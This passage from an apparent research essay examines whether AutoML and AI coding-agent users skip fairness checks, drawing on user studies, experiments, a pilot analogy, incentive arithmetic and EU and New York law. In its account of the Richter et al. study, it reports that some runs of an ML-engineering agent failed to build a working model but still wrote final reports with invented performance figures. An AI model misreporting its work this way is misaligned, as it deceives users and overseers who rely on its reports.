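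The technical results are encouraging. Among the work that Weerts and colleagues review, Perrone and colleagues (2021) found that tuning the settings of ordinary algorithms under a fairness constraint worked as well as algorithms designed for fairness, and sometimes better. Cruz and colleagues (2021) improved fairness metrics with only a small loss of accuracy. Wu and Wang (2021) extended FLAML so that it divides computing time during the search between finding more accurate models and reducing bias in promising ones. The thesis lists FLAML among the libraries with almost no fairness features, so a method can exist in research for years without reaching ordinary users.

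DataRobot's optional mitigation, by contrast, starts after the search has ranked the models. The software makes an adjusted copy of each of the three most accurate eligible models, so a fairer model in fourth place would be left out. One technique gives some rows of the training data more weight than others, and another changes the decisions in borderline cases. The mitigation also applies to one protected column at a time, so a user who corrects for sex would still have to check whether the gap by age changed.

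Weerts and colleagues support this line of research but worry about how people will use it. Users of a fairness-aware tool may expect it to find the right objective as well as the best model, and so scrutinise its choice less than a model built by hand. They may also ignore whatever the tool doesn't cover. For example, a tool might compare men with women and older applicants with younger ones, but not older women with everyone else. Users would then have to check the results for older women manually, and might prefer to skip that check.

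Marketing could make this worse. Esri writes that fairness features help ensure that a model "does not exhibit bias or discrimination against protected groups". A search that optimises one metric for one attribute can't ensure that. Unlike someone using an ordinary leaderboard, a user who believed the claim would have a reason to stop checking for bias.

The fear that non-expert AutoML users will accept default fairness settings unexamined is reasonable, but research has not yet confirmed it. To support it, Weerts and colleagues cite Skitka's flight experiments and a study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues (2020), neither of which involved AutoML. Even if users became less careful, a fairness-aware tool could still leave applicants better off.

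### When a language model writes the code

A growing number of people ask a language model to write their modelling code instead of using an AutoML product. This is effectively AutoML, and the default pipeline is the code the language model writes when the user doesn't mention fairness.

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on seven tasks, such as predicting creditworthiness or whether someone would reoffend. They wrote 50 versions of the request for each task. Each request listed the available columns without saying which to use. The columns included sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age, as well as irrelevant ones such as favourite colour.

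On average, the generated code used a sensitive attribute to make predictions in about 88% of cases, and the lowest rate for any language model was 71%. The code was selective about which attributes it used. Llama 3.3 70B's code, for example, kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers read a sample of the code and found no fairness-aware processing.

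A model that includes a sensitive attribute may or may not make biased predictions, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge, so they oversimplify when they treat the use of one as bias in itself. The absence of any fairness-aware processing is more relevant here, because it means that the code had the information needed to compare groups but used it only to predict.

The researchers' attempts to fix the problem are discouraging for non-experts, because the language models could recognise sensitive attributes in code but the user had to know what to ask for. Adding a general instruction to avoid biased code, which is probably what a worried loan officer would type, didn't help. Even after an explicit instruction not to use sensitive attributes, the models used them often. When the researchers showed them finished code and asked whether it used a sensitive attribute, the models recognised one about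 as well in modelling code as in simple if-then rules.

The study is limited as evidence about today's AI agents. All but one of the language models were open-weight, so anyone can download them, and they date from 2023 to 2025. Each wrote its code in one go, whereas an agent can run its code, look at the results and revise it. In the main test, the request didn't ask for any evaluation, so the lack of a fairness check is less striking than it would be in a complete project. Current agents may do better, but this experiment gives no reason to assume they do.

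Developers can also build an agent specifically for fairness, such as the one Dai and Zhang (2025) present in *FairAgent*. It examines a dataset for possible bias, prepares the data and applies mitigation according to the user's requirements. This removes much of the technical work, which should help people who want a fair model but don't know how to build one. People who have never thought about fairness won't use it, because they have no reason to choose it over an ordinary agent.

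A conversational agent may not have a fairness panel. A DataRobot user might come across the Bias and Fairness tab while looking for something else, but someone who types a request and receives a trained model sees only what the agent includes.

### What users have told researchers

Audits can't show how people behave, so researchers have also interviewed users and watched them work. Most of this research dates from 2019 to 2023, before agents could build models by themselves, and most of the participants were professionals.

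In *Trust in AutoML* (2020), Drozdal, Weisz and colleagues studied what makes data scientists trust an automatically built model. They used interviews, a controlled experiment and a card-sorting task, and defined trust as willingness to deploy the model. Features that made the tool more transparent increased both trust and understanding. Of the information they considered, participants found performance metrics and visualisations the most important.

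A leaderboard already shows how well a model performs. If data scientists decide whether to trust a model mainly by its performance, an accuracy of 87% could persuade them to deploy the invented loan model without checking its results for group B. But willingness to deploy is an awkward measure of trust here. A transparent tool might improve data scientists' judgment, making them more willing to deploy good models and less willing to deploy bad ones, or it might just make them more willing to deploy any model.

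Users in other interviews were more suspicious. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) held semi-structured interviews with 19 AutoML users for *AutoML in the Wild*, asking about the obstacles they had met in real work. The main obstacles were that the tools were hard to customise, opaque and risky for private data. The users found workarounds and decided case by case whether AutoML suited a task.

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 people from organisations of different sizes, who described a related tension. AutoML appealed to them because it was fast, but overseeing it properly took time, and the charts meant to help with oversight often balanced speed and oversight poorly.

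Unlike the complacent operators in the flight simulations, the interviewees questioned their tools, restricted what they used them for and sometimes avoided them. A few may have been closer to disuse than to misuse. But the interviews are weak evidence against complacency. People who agree to talk to a researcher about AutoML are probably more thoughtful about it than most, and they may remember their own habits as better than they were. They can also be cautious about one thing and not another. Fairness wasn't among the three main obstacles that Sun and colleagues identified, so a user could work hard to get around a tool's limits on customisation and never compare its results by group.

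In studies of fairness itself, the problem looks less like trust. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked industry practitioners to think aloud as they worked with fairness toolkits, code libraries for measuring and reducing gaps between groups, and followed up with an anonymous survey. The participants knew the checks existed and were trying to run them, but they needed more help relating the metrics to their own situation and discussing the results with colleagues.

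Madaio and colleagues (2022) found similar difficulties in interviews and workshops with 33 AI practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They asked about the check at issue here, comparing a system's performance across demographic groups. Practitioners struggled to choose metrics, decide which groups mattered and find suitable data. Business priorities, including pressure to deploy systems at scale, also got in the way. If professionals with colleagues to consult find these decisions hard, a personnel manager who opens DataRobot's fairness settings for the first time may reasonably leave them unchanged because of difficulty or lack of time, rather than trust in the software.

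The clearest signs of over-trust come from Kaur and colleagues, who watched 11 data scientists use tools that explain a model's predictions and surveyed 197 more. Many took the tools' output at face value, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Counting how many users open a fairness panel would therefore not be enough, because some of them would take a pass as proof that the model is fair.

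None of these studies measured how often non-experts open a fairness panel, or what they change when they do. Vendors could find out from their own usage records. To improve the product, *Designing for Ethical AI* recommends that vendors track how often people use fairness features. If users must find the panel themselves, the same figures would show how many leave the defaults unexamined.

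## Experiments with people who build models

To learn why non-experts might leave a fairness panel closed, researchers have to have people build models under different conditions. A few experiments have done this since 2019, but only one used anything like an AutoML tool. The results most relevant to complacency come from people who wrote their own code.

### A warning and a chart

Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) ran the closest test in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*. They recruited 48 people online in the United States, all with at least some college education, and asked each to build a model that predicts mortgage decisions, using 10,000 past applications. Participants ticked boxes to choose from columns that included income and loan amount as well as race, gender and ethnicity. They then picked one of three algorithms and pressed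 a button to train the model. They had ten minutes to try different combinations.

Half of them saw only each model's accuracy and its F1 score, which falls if the model approves the wrong people or misses the right ones. The other half also saw a warning and a chart. The warning appeared below the boxes if they ticked race, gender or ethnicity: "Caution: You have selected training fields that can potentially introduce bias into the model." They could carry on without responding. After training, the chart showed the share of successful applicants in each group whom the model would also approve.

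Li and Toxtli-Hernández excluded 14 participants for failing attention checks or not following instructions, which left 17 in each half.

| Average result | Performance scores only | With warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes used, out of 3 | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.142 | 0.047 |
| Usability of the tool, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Moral acceptability of own model, from 1 to 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 |

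Of the four differences, only those in attributes and in the equal opportunity gap are statistically significant. If someone picked one participant at random from each half, the one who had the warning and chart would have built the model with the smaller gap about four times out of five.

So non-experts can respond to a fairness prompt even when they are short of time. But the experiment provides little evidence about defaults, because the tool had no default fairness setting to accept and the experiment didn't measure whether people looked for unfairness. Participants had to tick a box to use race, and the typical participant without warnings ticked all three boxes. These participants were told to get the highest accuracy and F1 score, and an extra column often helps with that. They also couldn't check fairness, because their version of the tool didn't show results by group.

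The participants who saw only performance scores don't seem to have been very trusting either. They rated the moral acceptability of using their models for real loan decisions slightly below the midpoint of the scale. People who over-trusted the tool would presumably have rated them higher, though some participants may have been worried about accuracy rather than fairness.

Li and Toxtli-Hernández tested the warning and the chart only as a pair, so either one could account for most of the effect. Several participants said that the warning had influenced their choice of columns, but people still relied mainly on performance scores. The paper gives the length of the task as ten minutes in most places and five in another. This discrepancy matters because the result is about people in a hurry. The study also excluded people who didn't pay attention, which is normal in online research, but they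 might be the most interesting participants in a study of complacency.

The mortgage data record what lenders decided, not whether borrowers repaid. "Qualified" therefore means that a lender approved the applicant, and a model with no gap on this measure could still repeat lenders' unfair decisions.

The prompt's effect is consistent with most of the rival explanations. People who had never thought about bias would learn of it from the warning, and inattentive people would start paying attention. Others might do what the researchers seemed to want, since "Caution" reads as advice. If complacency were the cause, the effect should wear off as the tool kept working, but a single ten-minute session can't show that.

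### Data scientists who write their own code

Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, studied 51 people who built a loan model by writing Python code. Such people are hard to recruit. On the website that supplied most of them, 4,771 people took a screening test, 207 qualified and 42 finished the study. Each participant received $80 for about two hours' work. The researchers asked them to take as much care as they would in their jobs, and told them that the model would decide on loans without human oversight. They didn't say that the model should be accurate or fair.

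The researchers had invented the data so that it contained problems to find. A rule that did not use race directly had approved 60% of white applicants and only 13% of Black applicants, because race affected income, ZIP code and the type of loan people asked for. Women with approved loans often had no income recorded.

Retrograde is an add-on that displays notices about protected attributes, proxies, missing data and differences in errors between groups. Seventeen participants never saw its notices, 17 saw them all near the end, and 17 saw them as they worked.

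| | No notices | Notices at the end | Notices throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender to predict | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Used ZIP code to predict | 9 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Deleted every row with a missing value | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Average gap between racial groups in F1 score | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average equal opportunity gap between racial groups | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

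Harrison and colleagues ran no significance tests on these counts because the groups were small, and they warn against treating them as general proportions. By a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 12 against 5 about 4% of the time, and one as large as 11 against 5 about 8% of the time.

The notices seem to have changed participants' behavior more than their models' equal opportunity gap, which had a median of 0.21 without notices and 0.20 with notices throughout. The published error rates are also inconsistent. The shares of qualified people a model approves and rejects should add up to 1, but the averages for the group without notices are 0.65 and 0.47. It is therefore safer to rely on the behavioral results than on the fairness measurements.

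Harrison and colleagues also read the code of the 34 people who had no notices while they worked, to see whether any had made the same calculations for themselves. None had calculated errors by group. Five had examined a confusion matrix or a score such as F1, but only for all applicants together. Nearly everyone had looked for missing values, because most of the available algorithms won't run until the user deals with them. Nobody had examined whether values were missing more often for women, a problem that didn't stop their work.

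Some participants knew that using race was a problem and used it anyway. Of the 17 people who never saw a notice, 12 used race or gender and seven called this a problem in the survey, so at least two did both. One participant who saw notices throughout kept the columns because they made the model more accurate. Another, who saw the notices late and used race, wrote that the model "can't be exactly fair". These look like action errors, in which people knowingly choose the worse option, and neither over-trust nor ignorance explains them well. However, the final survey asked about fairness directly, so some people may have recognised the problem only when they read the question.

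A research group that includes Ziwei Dong and Emily Wall has tried to change this behaviour. In *A Design Space of Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Barrett and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework of ways to influence data scientists, from pop-up messages to a compulsory review before deployment, and used it to classify 23 existing tools. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) then tested two approaches on 12 data scientists, each with at least five years' experience.

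Each of the 12 participants built two models, one predicting credit risk and the other income, in separate sessions of about an hour held at least a day apart. In the first session, they used an ordinary programming notebook with its AI features switched off. In the second, six began by reading a short passage about unfairness, such as one on bias in bank lending, and the other six used Aequitas, a free toolkit that measures differences between groups. The recruitment messages hadn't mentioned fairness.

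In the first session, all 12 participants examined their model's overall performance, but none audited its predictions for bias. In the second, four of the six who had read the passage did an audit, as did all six who had the toolkit. Everyone worked without help first, so practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose may explain some of the improvement. But this order also makes the first-session result more credible, because nothing had yet drawn anyone's attention to fairness.

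The four who audited after reading the passage had been given no new software. They must already have known how to compare groups, or been able to work it out, so lack of skill can't be why they hadn't done it the first time. One participant in the toolkit group said he normally cares only about accuracy and F1, which sounds like a matter of priorities but could equally be a habit.

The toolkit group also produced much fairer models by one measure, the share of positive predictions that were wrong for the disadvantaged group divided by the same share for the advantaged group. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal. The toolkit group's average ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18. The other participants' average fell from 2.05 to 1.65, a drop that could be due to chance. These figures deserve some caution because average accuracy was only about 60% throughout, while always predicting the more common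 outcome would be right at least 70% of the time in the standard versions of both datasets.

### Checking can't fall below zero

Skitka's flight experiment could reveal complacency because the students without an aid missed few events, which left plenty of room for the aided students to do worse. The data scientists who worked by hand, without notices or a toolkit, never compared errors by group, so a comparison with them can't show whether an AutoML tool makes people check less.

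The two experiments give a rough upper limit on how much complacency can explain. Complacency can only explain the behaviour of people who would compare groups if they built a model by hand but don't when they use the tool. In the experiments, 46 people built models without any early prompt, and none compared groups. If they were a random sample and more than about 6% of people would make the comparison by hand, there would be at least a 95% chance that at least one of the 46 would have done so. So even if no AutoML user ever ran a fairness check, complacency would account for at most about six in every 100 of them, because the rest wouldn't have checked by hand either.

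The limit is uncertain, partly because 17 of the 46 received results by group near the end, which gave them less reason to calculate their own. Without those 17, the count is zero out of 29 and the limit rises to about 10%. Also, none of the 46 had to defend a model to a real employer or regulator. The interviewed practitioners who struggled with fairness toolkits were trying to run checks, so *m* must be well above zero in some workplaces.

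The bigger difficulty is that data scientists aren't non-expert AutoML users. Few non-experts would know how to compare errors between groups, so they might check even less when building a model by hand, and complacency would then explain even less of their failure to check. But without AutoML, a loan officer wouldn't build a model by hand. She would go on judging applications one at a time, and she might notice that she kept refusing people from the same part of town. If she stopped noticing once a model made the decisions, neither experiment could detect that loss of checking.

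Someone who favors the complacency explanation could also object that these data scientists weren't really working by hand, because they used scikit-learn, a library that trains a model and reports its accuracy in a few lines of code. One participant, whom the notices had alerted to poor performance for some racial groups, said that the problem "didn't appear in the sklearn metrics". Perhaps programmers are complacent about their libraries as non-experts are about leaderboards. But this stretches the concept to cover nearly everyone who uses software, which is what Dekker and Hollnagel complained about. The claim would also need evidence that people check more without the library.

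For tools that run no fairness check by default, the experiments considerably weaken the case that complacency is the main reason users don't look for fairness problems. They have no bearing on preset checks that wrongly report a pass, because no one in either experiment saw one. The mammography and flight experiments are still the best guide to those.

### Prompts and what people can do about them

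The largest experiment suggests that reminding people about fairness may not help much by itself, although it ought to help if most people don't check because fairness doesn't come to mind. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 machine learning engineers predicted the maths test results of 20,000 people from biographical details. Most of the engineers did the task as graded homework for a university training course, and the others were freelancers.

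Each engineer worked under one of four conditions. One group received training data that represented the population properly. The other three received data with a realistic flaw in how people came to be included. In the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the flaw as a bias against women. Of these three groups, one received only the data, one also received a reminder that the data might be biased, and one received the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw. To test for bias directly, the researchers included pairs of people who differed only in gender.

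Better data helped most. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when the data were good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and overall the group given the guide produced worse algorithms than the group given only the reminder.

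Weak incentives don't obviously explain why Cowgill's reminder had little effect on bias while the mortgage prompt had a large effect. According to the registration, grades and prizes in Cowgill's experiment depended on accuracy in a representative population, so correcting the bias should have earned engineers a better result. In the mortgage experiment, by contrast, participants had to predict lenders' past decisions as accurately as possible, so giving up a useful column could have lowered their score.

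One likely reason is that the participants with mortgage data could see what to do. The warning appeared as they ticked the box, and they only had to untick it. Cowgill's engineers had to work out who was missing from their data and adjust for it. The results from Retrograde fit this explanation. Notices throughout the task were associated with a large drop in the use of race and gender, which anyone can delete, but hardly any drop in the use of ZIP code, which may also carry useful information. Participants said they wanted more guidance on what to do. This explanation is only plausible, because it rests on comparing different experiments with different people.

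It would mean that a prompt in an AutoML tool could get users to drop the race column while doing little about postcodes or skewed records. Users might well believe dropping the column had solved the problem.

Timing also matters. People who saw Retrograde's notices near the end used race and gender almost as often as people who saw none, although they still had time to change their models. One participant reported not fully taking the notices into account because they appeared only at the end. The late notices may still have influenced which model people submitted, since the average gap in F1 score between racial groups was 0.23 with them and 0.33 without. A fairness panel that opens after training comes similarly late. It might help users choose between models on the leaderboard, but by then they may be reluctant to reconsider which columns the model uses.

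A sense of responsibility might make people more willing to act. In *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) gave 263 American programmers a text that described technology as either under people's control or developing beyond their influence. Those who read that people are in control were more inclined to say they would correct bias in AI. The effect was mainly among programmers who were more comfortable with inequality between groups; the others had strong intentions whichever text they read. But the programmers didn't build anything, so the study doesn't show whether they would act on their intentions. Some Retrograde participants kept race in their models while calling it unfair.

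Even a user who wants a fair model may struggle to get one from an AI agent. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two agents that write, run and revise modelling code on their own. The agents had to build a model to detect skin cancer from photographs, using training data that included skin-tone labels. The researchers wrote four versions of the request, ranging from a dermatologist's plain description to detailed instructions on fairness methods, and ran each agent seven times on each version.

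An agent called AIDE never calculated a fairness metric when the request didn't mention fairness. Adding "Be fair towards skin tone" made no difference, and the agent's code didn't read the column that records skin tone. When the request named a specific metric, three of the seven runs monitored fairness correctly. When the request also suggested methods, all seven did, but the models were still often close to guessing for patients with the darkest skin. Until the researchers repaired the software, some runs failed to execute any working model but still produced a final report with invented performance figures.

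The agents used OpenAI models from 2025, and current ones may well do better. But the experiment shows how a prompt could change what the user asks for without changing what the tool produces. A warning might lead a dermatologist to ask for a fair model, and she could still receive the same unchecked code as before.

### Non-experts who are shown a fairness panel

Prompting people to check fairness information helps only if they can understand it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, none of whom were technical specialists. The participants used a dashboard the researchers had designed with staff from a large company. It showed four fairness metrics for an algorithm that suggests job vacancies, along with explanations, charts and an overall fairness score. The researchers had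 created the data and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency.

After a tutorial of about nine minutes, participants chose an attribute and named the group that fared worst on it. Forty-two of the 70 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of a group ("female"). Of the 14 who were wrong, only four named the wrong group, and most of the others were too vague. Most of the non-experts could therefore find a disadvantaged group within about an hour of first seeing the tool, which is encouraging for vendors who might switch a panel on by default.

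Participants didn't need to understand the dashboard well to find the right group. Their median score on a test about it was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and neither score predicted who would succeed. People who spent more time on the task were more likely to find the group, but they may just have been more interested, so this doesn't show that taking longer helps. The test scores don't measure knowledge of fairness metrics alone, because 72% of the marks involved the overall fairness score.

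People's confidence that they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). A personnel manager who has attended a talk on fairness may therefore feel confident reading the panel and still misread it. The metrics are easy to confuse. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio as a group's rate of suggestions divided by that of the most favoured group, so a low ratio signals discrimination. But later in the paper, they cite the belief that a high ratio means a fair algorithm as an example of a misunderstanding.

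The experiment had no comparison group without the dashboard. The researchers had told everyone to look for bias, so it tested whether participants could find bias rather than whether they would look for it unprompted. Even so, participants left parts of the dashboard unused. Only ten of the 70 used one page for its intended task, working out which other attributes might lie behind a bias. Usage logs did not correlate with understanding. A person might hover over an explanation out of curiosity or confusion, and the log would look the same. A log of what AutoML users open would have the same weakness.

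### What a comparison with manual work would need

None of these experiments compared non-experts using AutoML with similar people doing the same work by hand. In 2023, Weerts and colleagues called for AutoML researchers to work with human-computer interaction specialists on "potential automation bias", and this comparison is the obvious first study.

Researchers could run such an experiment without teaching anyone to program. Some participants could use an ordinary AutoML tool, while others went through the same steps with guidance, choosing columns, deciding how to fill in missing values, comparing a few candidate models and setting the threshold. All participants would have the same data, with the same hidden gap between groups in the data, and the same button for showing results by group. They would all need the button because calculating errors by hand takes more effort than opening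 a panel, and researchers could otherwise mistake a difference in effort for a difference in attention.

Both groups would also need a short lesson on what a fairness check is, like the briefing Skitka gave her students. Without it, so few people in either group might press the button that the experiment would find no difference even if AutoML makes people complacent. The result would then apply only to users who know about fairness checks, and many non-experts don't. Adding two groups without the lesson would show how much of the neglect comes from not knowing what a fairness check is.

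Each participant should build several models, with a serious gap only in a late one. Complacency is supposed to grow while a tool appears to work, so a fall in checking over the first few models would suggest complacency, particularly if the fall was steeper with AutoML than by hand, since boredom would presumably reduce checking in both groups.

The experiment would have to be larger than most so far. If 30% of people checked when working by hand and 10% did with AutoML, researchers would need about 62 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 5% and zero, they would need about 150. The mortgage and Retrograde experiments had 17 people in each group, and the trial by Dong and colleagues had six. Cowgill's had roughly 100, but most of them came from a machine learning course.

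## Where AutoML users differ from pilots, and what that does to the prediction

No experiment has compared non-experts using AutoML with similar people building models by hand, so the case for complacency still depends largely on an analogy with pilots and other people who supervise automation. AutoML users' situation differs from theirs in at least seven ways. Two of these differences should make AutoML users more likely than pilots to check, and the other five should make them less likely, mostly for reasons that have little to do with trusting the software.

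### The task

Pilots have to monitor their instruments for the whole flight, while AutoML users set up a model once. Checking the fairness settings once before deployment takes no sustained vigilance, so users should be more likely to do it. But they also have fewer chances to check. If a pilot has an independent 10% chance of glancing at a neglected gauge each minute, the chance of at least one glance in 20 minutes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A user with a 10% chance of opening the fairness panel before deployment may never have another reason to open it.

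A model that treats groups equally at launch can develop a gap later, as different people start to apply, so fairness checks should continue after set-up. Weerts and colleagues include monitoring after deployment in their account of how to build a model, but *Designing for Ethical AI* found few built-in systems for monitoring bias at that stage. If a bank asked its loan officer to review a fairness report every month, her job would be more like a pilot's, and many months of reports showing no problem could well make her complacent.

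Pilots also do several things at once, while someone choosing the settings for a model usually has only that to do. This again should make checking more likely, because people in the flight simulations caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task. Taken strictly, the attention model predicts that AutoML users will neglect the fairness check only if other work distracts them, for example if the loan officer answers email while the software trains its models and comes back to a finished leaderboard. That probably happens a lot, but email could just as easily make her forget a check when she builds a model by hand.

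### What there is to see

A pilot can see a failing engine on a gauge, but an AutoML user can't see a gap in a model's results between groups until someone asks the software to calculate it. A loan officer using AutoML has to think of the question, find the right menu and choose which groups to compare, which makes her much less likely to check. Complacency also describes her behavior less well, since she can't have stopped watching something that was never on the screen. The difference mostly disappears if the vendor turns on the fairness panel for every user.

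Pilots also know what a correct reading looks like. A loan officer who opens a fairness panel may find an acceptable ratio of approval rates next to a worrying equal opportunity gap, with no guidance on which matters more. The metrics reflect different views of what is wrong. Equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups, among both qualified and unqualified people. Weerts and colleagues explain that it treats the recorded outcomes as correct and so tends to preserve the status quo, whereas demographic parity doesn't.

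Disagreement over fairness metrics also makes users less likely to check the default settings, because someone who expects a confusing answer has less reason to look for one. The same disagreement makes it harder to criticise a user who examines the settings, can't decide, and keeps the vendor's preset.

### Who finds out, and who pays

A pilot who misses a fault often learns of it within minutes, but a loan officer may never learn that her model turned away creditworthy people. Without that feedback, she becomes less likely to check over time, as the idea of learned carelessness predicts. But the lack of feedback can't explain why someone would skip the check on her first model.

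Pilots also have a stronger motive to check the automation, because they are aboard the aircraft. An unfair loan model hurts applicants whom its builder may never meet.

Finally, airlines train pilots to monitor their instruments and make it part of the job. A bank may never have told its loan officer that she is responsible for comparing a model's results across groups, which makes her less likely to do it. If nobody has set a standard for checking, it is also unclear what she would be falling short of, so Moray's objection to the laboratory studies applies here too.

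The comparison with pilots therefore strengthens the prediction that AutoML users will leave the default fairness settings unexamined, but it makes complacency a less convincing explanation. Of the five differences that discourage checking, only the lack of feedback does so by letting users' trust in the tool grow.

### When skipping the check pays

Including the applicants' losses in the earlier calculation shows how far a user's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose that a fairness check takes $200 worth of a user's time. There is a 30% chance that the model has a harmful disparity, a 50% chance that the check leads to a fix, and a loss to applicants of $20,000 if nobody fixes it. The expected value of the check to everyone affected is

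0.30 × 0.50 × $20,000 = $3,000,

or 15 times its cost. But if the user bears only 2% of the loss, perhaps through a small risk of a reprimand, the check is worth 2% of $3,000 to her, which is $60. She comes out $140 ahead by skipping it, while everyone together would have come out $2,800 ahead if she had done it.

Even if she were certain that the model was unfair, the check would be worth 0.50 × 2% × $20,000 = $200 to her, exactly what it costs, so a warning not to trust the tool too much couldn't give her a self-interested reason to check.

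The user would have a financial reason to check the fairness settings if she bore more than about 6.7% of the loss ($200 out of $3,000), or if the check cost her less than $60. If $200 pays for four hours of her time, the check would have to take less than 72 minutes. Reading a panel that is already on might take ten minutes. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness-aware AutoML could greatly reduce the time and expertise needed to evaluate models on several metrics, so vendors may find it easier to lower the cost of checking than regulators would find it to increase her share of the loss.

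The calculation assumes that the user cares only about herself, and few people are that selfish. If she also counted each dollar the applicants lose as five cents of her own, the check would be worth $210 to her and she would do it. Weak incentives are therefore the most convincing explanation when the user isn't thinking about the applicants at all, perhaps because she has never heard that an accurate model can treat them unfairly.

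The bank's interests may differ from those of the employee who uses the AutoML tool. If the bank would bear 20% of the loss, through lawsuits and good customers turned away, checking the default fairness setting is worth $600 to the bank. The bank should want the check done even though the employee has no reason to do it, and can give her one by making it part of her job. The bank's share of the loss depends partly on the law.

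### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. *Annex III* classifies systems as high-risk if employers use them to select or promote people, or if lenders use them to evaluate creditworthiness. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which *Article 3* defines to include an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A bank whose loan officer builds a credit model in an AutoML tool would therefore probably be the model's provider, with the legal duties of a software developer.

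The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires that training, validation and testing data be examined for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and it requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. It doesn't specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups. Because the requirement concerns data, a bank might check its records for skew and conclude that it had complied without calculating how many creditworthy people the model rejects in each group.

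The AI Act names automation bias in *Article 14* (European Commission), which requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. This requirement applies while the system is in use, so it covers a loan officer reading the model's scores but not the same officer accepting the top model on a leaderboard, which is the behaviour at issue here. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Awareness may have little effect anyway, since Skitka's students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions after a briefing on this tendency.

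None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The previous date was 2 August 2026, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body. Systems already in service on the new date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that deploys a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't change the design significantly, which gives it a reason to keep the defaults it started with.

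Some of the amended rules already apply. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. They may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would be inadequate and no other party has access. The ban on outside access could make it awkward to upload the data to a vendor's cloud. The European Union expressly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

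From December 2027, AutoML vendors may have to help providers of high-risk systems comply. A provider and the suppliers of its tools must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to do so. A bank could use this requirement to demand results by group from its vendor. Free and open-source tools are exempt, and the exemption would probably cover code libraries such as AutoGluon and FLAML.

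### What American law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower but already in force. The head of the agency that enforces it, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the city council that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must publish information about the audit (Mayuga, 2025, *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066*). The auditor must be independent, and candidates must get ten business days' notice (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). A personnel manager who screens candidates with an AutoML model could easily come under this law.

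The law requires someone to compare groups even if the manager never opens a fairness panel. But *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the audits as measuring only disparate impact, meaning differences in selection rates, by race and gender. An audit of a hiring model like the invented loan model would show a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 and could miss the much larger gap among qualified people. The manager may also decide that fairness is now the auditor's job.

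The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 potential violations at 32 companies, where the city's agency had found one. If the agency catches about one violation in 17, a single fine of $500 to $1,500, the range Langley gives, has an expected cost of $29 to $88. That is less than the $140 that the user in the earlier example saves by not checking, and the employer, not the user, pays the fine. Repeated violations would cost more, but only after the agency had noticed the employer.

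Enforcement may be getting tougher. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the agency has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, which has more money and staff. That advice is about the agency's work in general, and law firms have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent.

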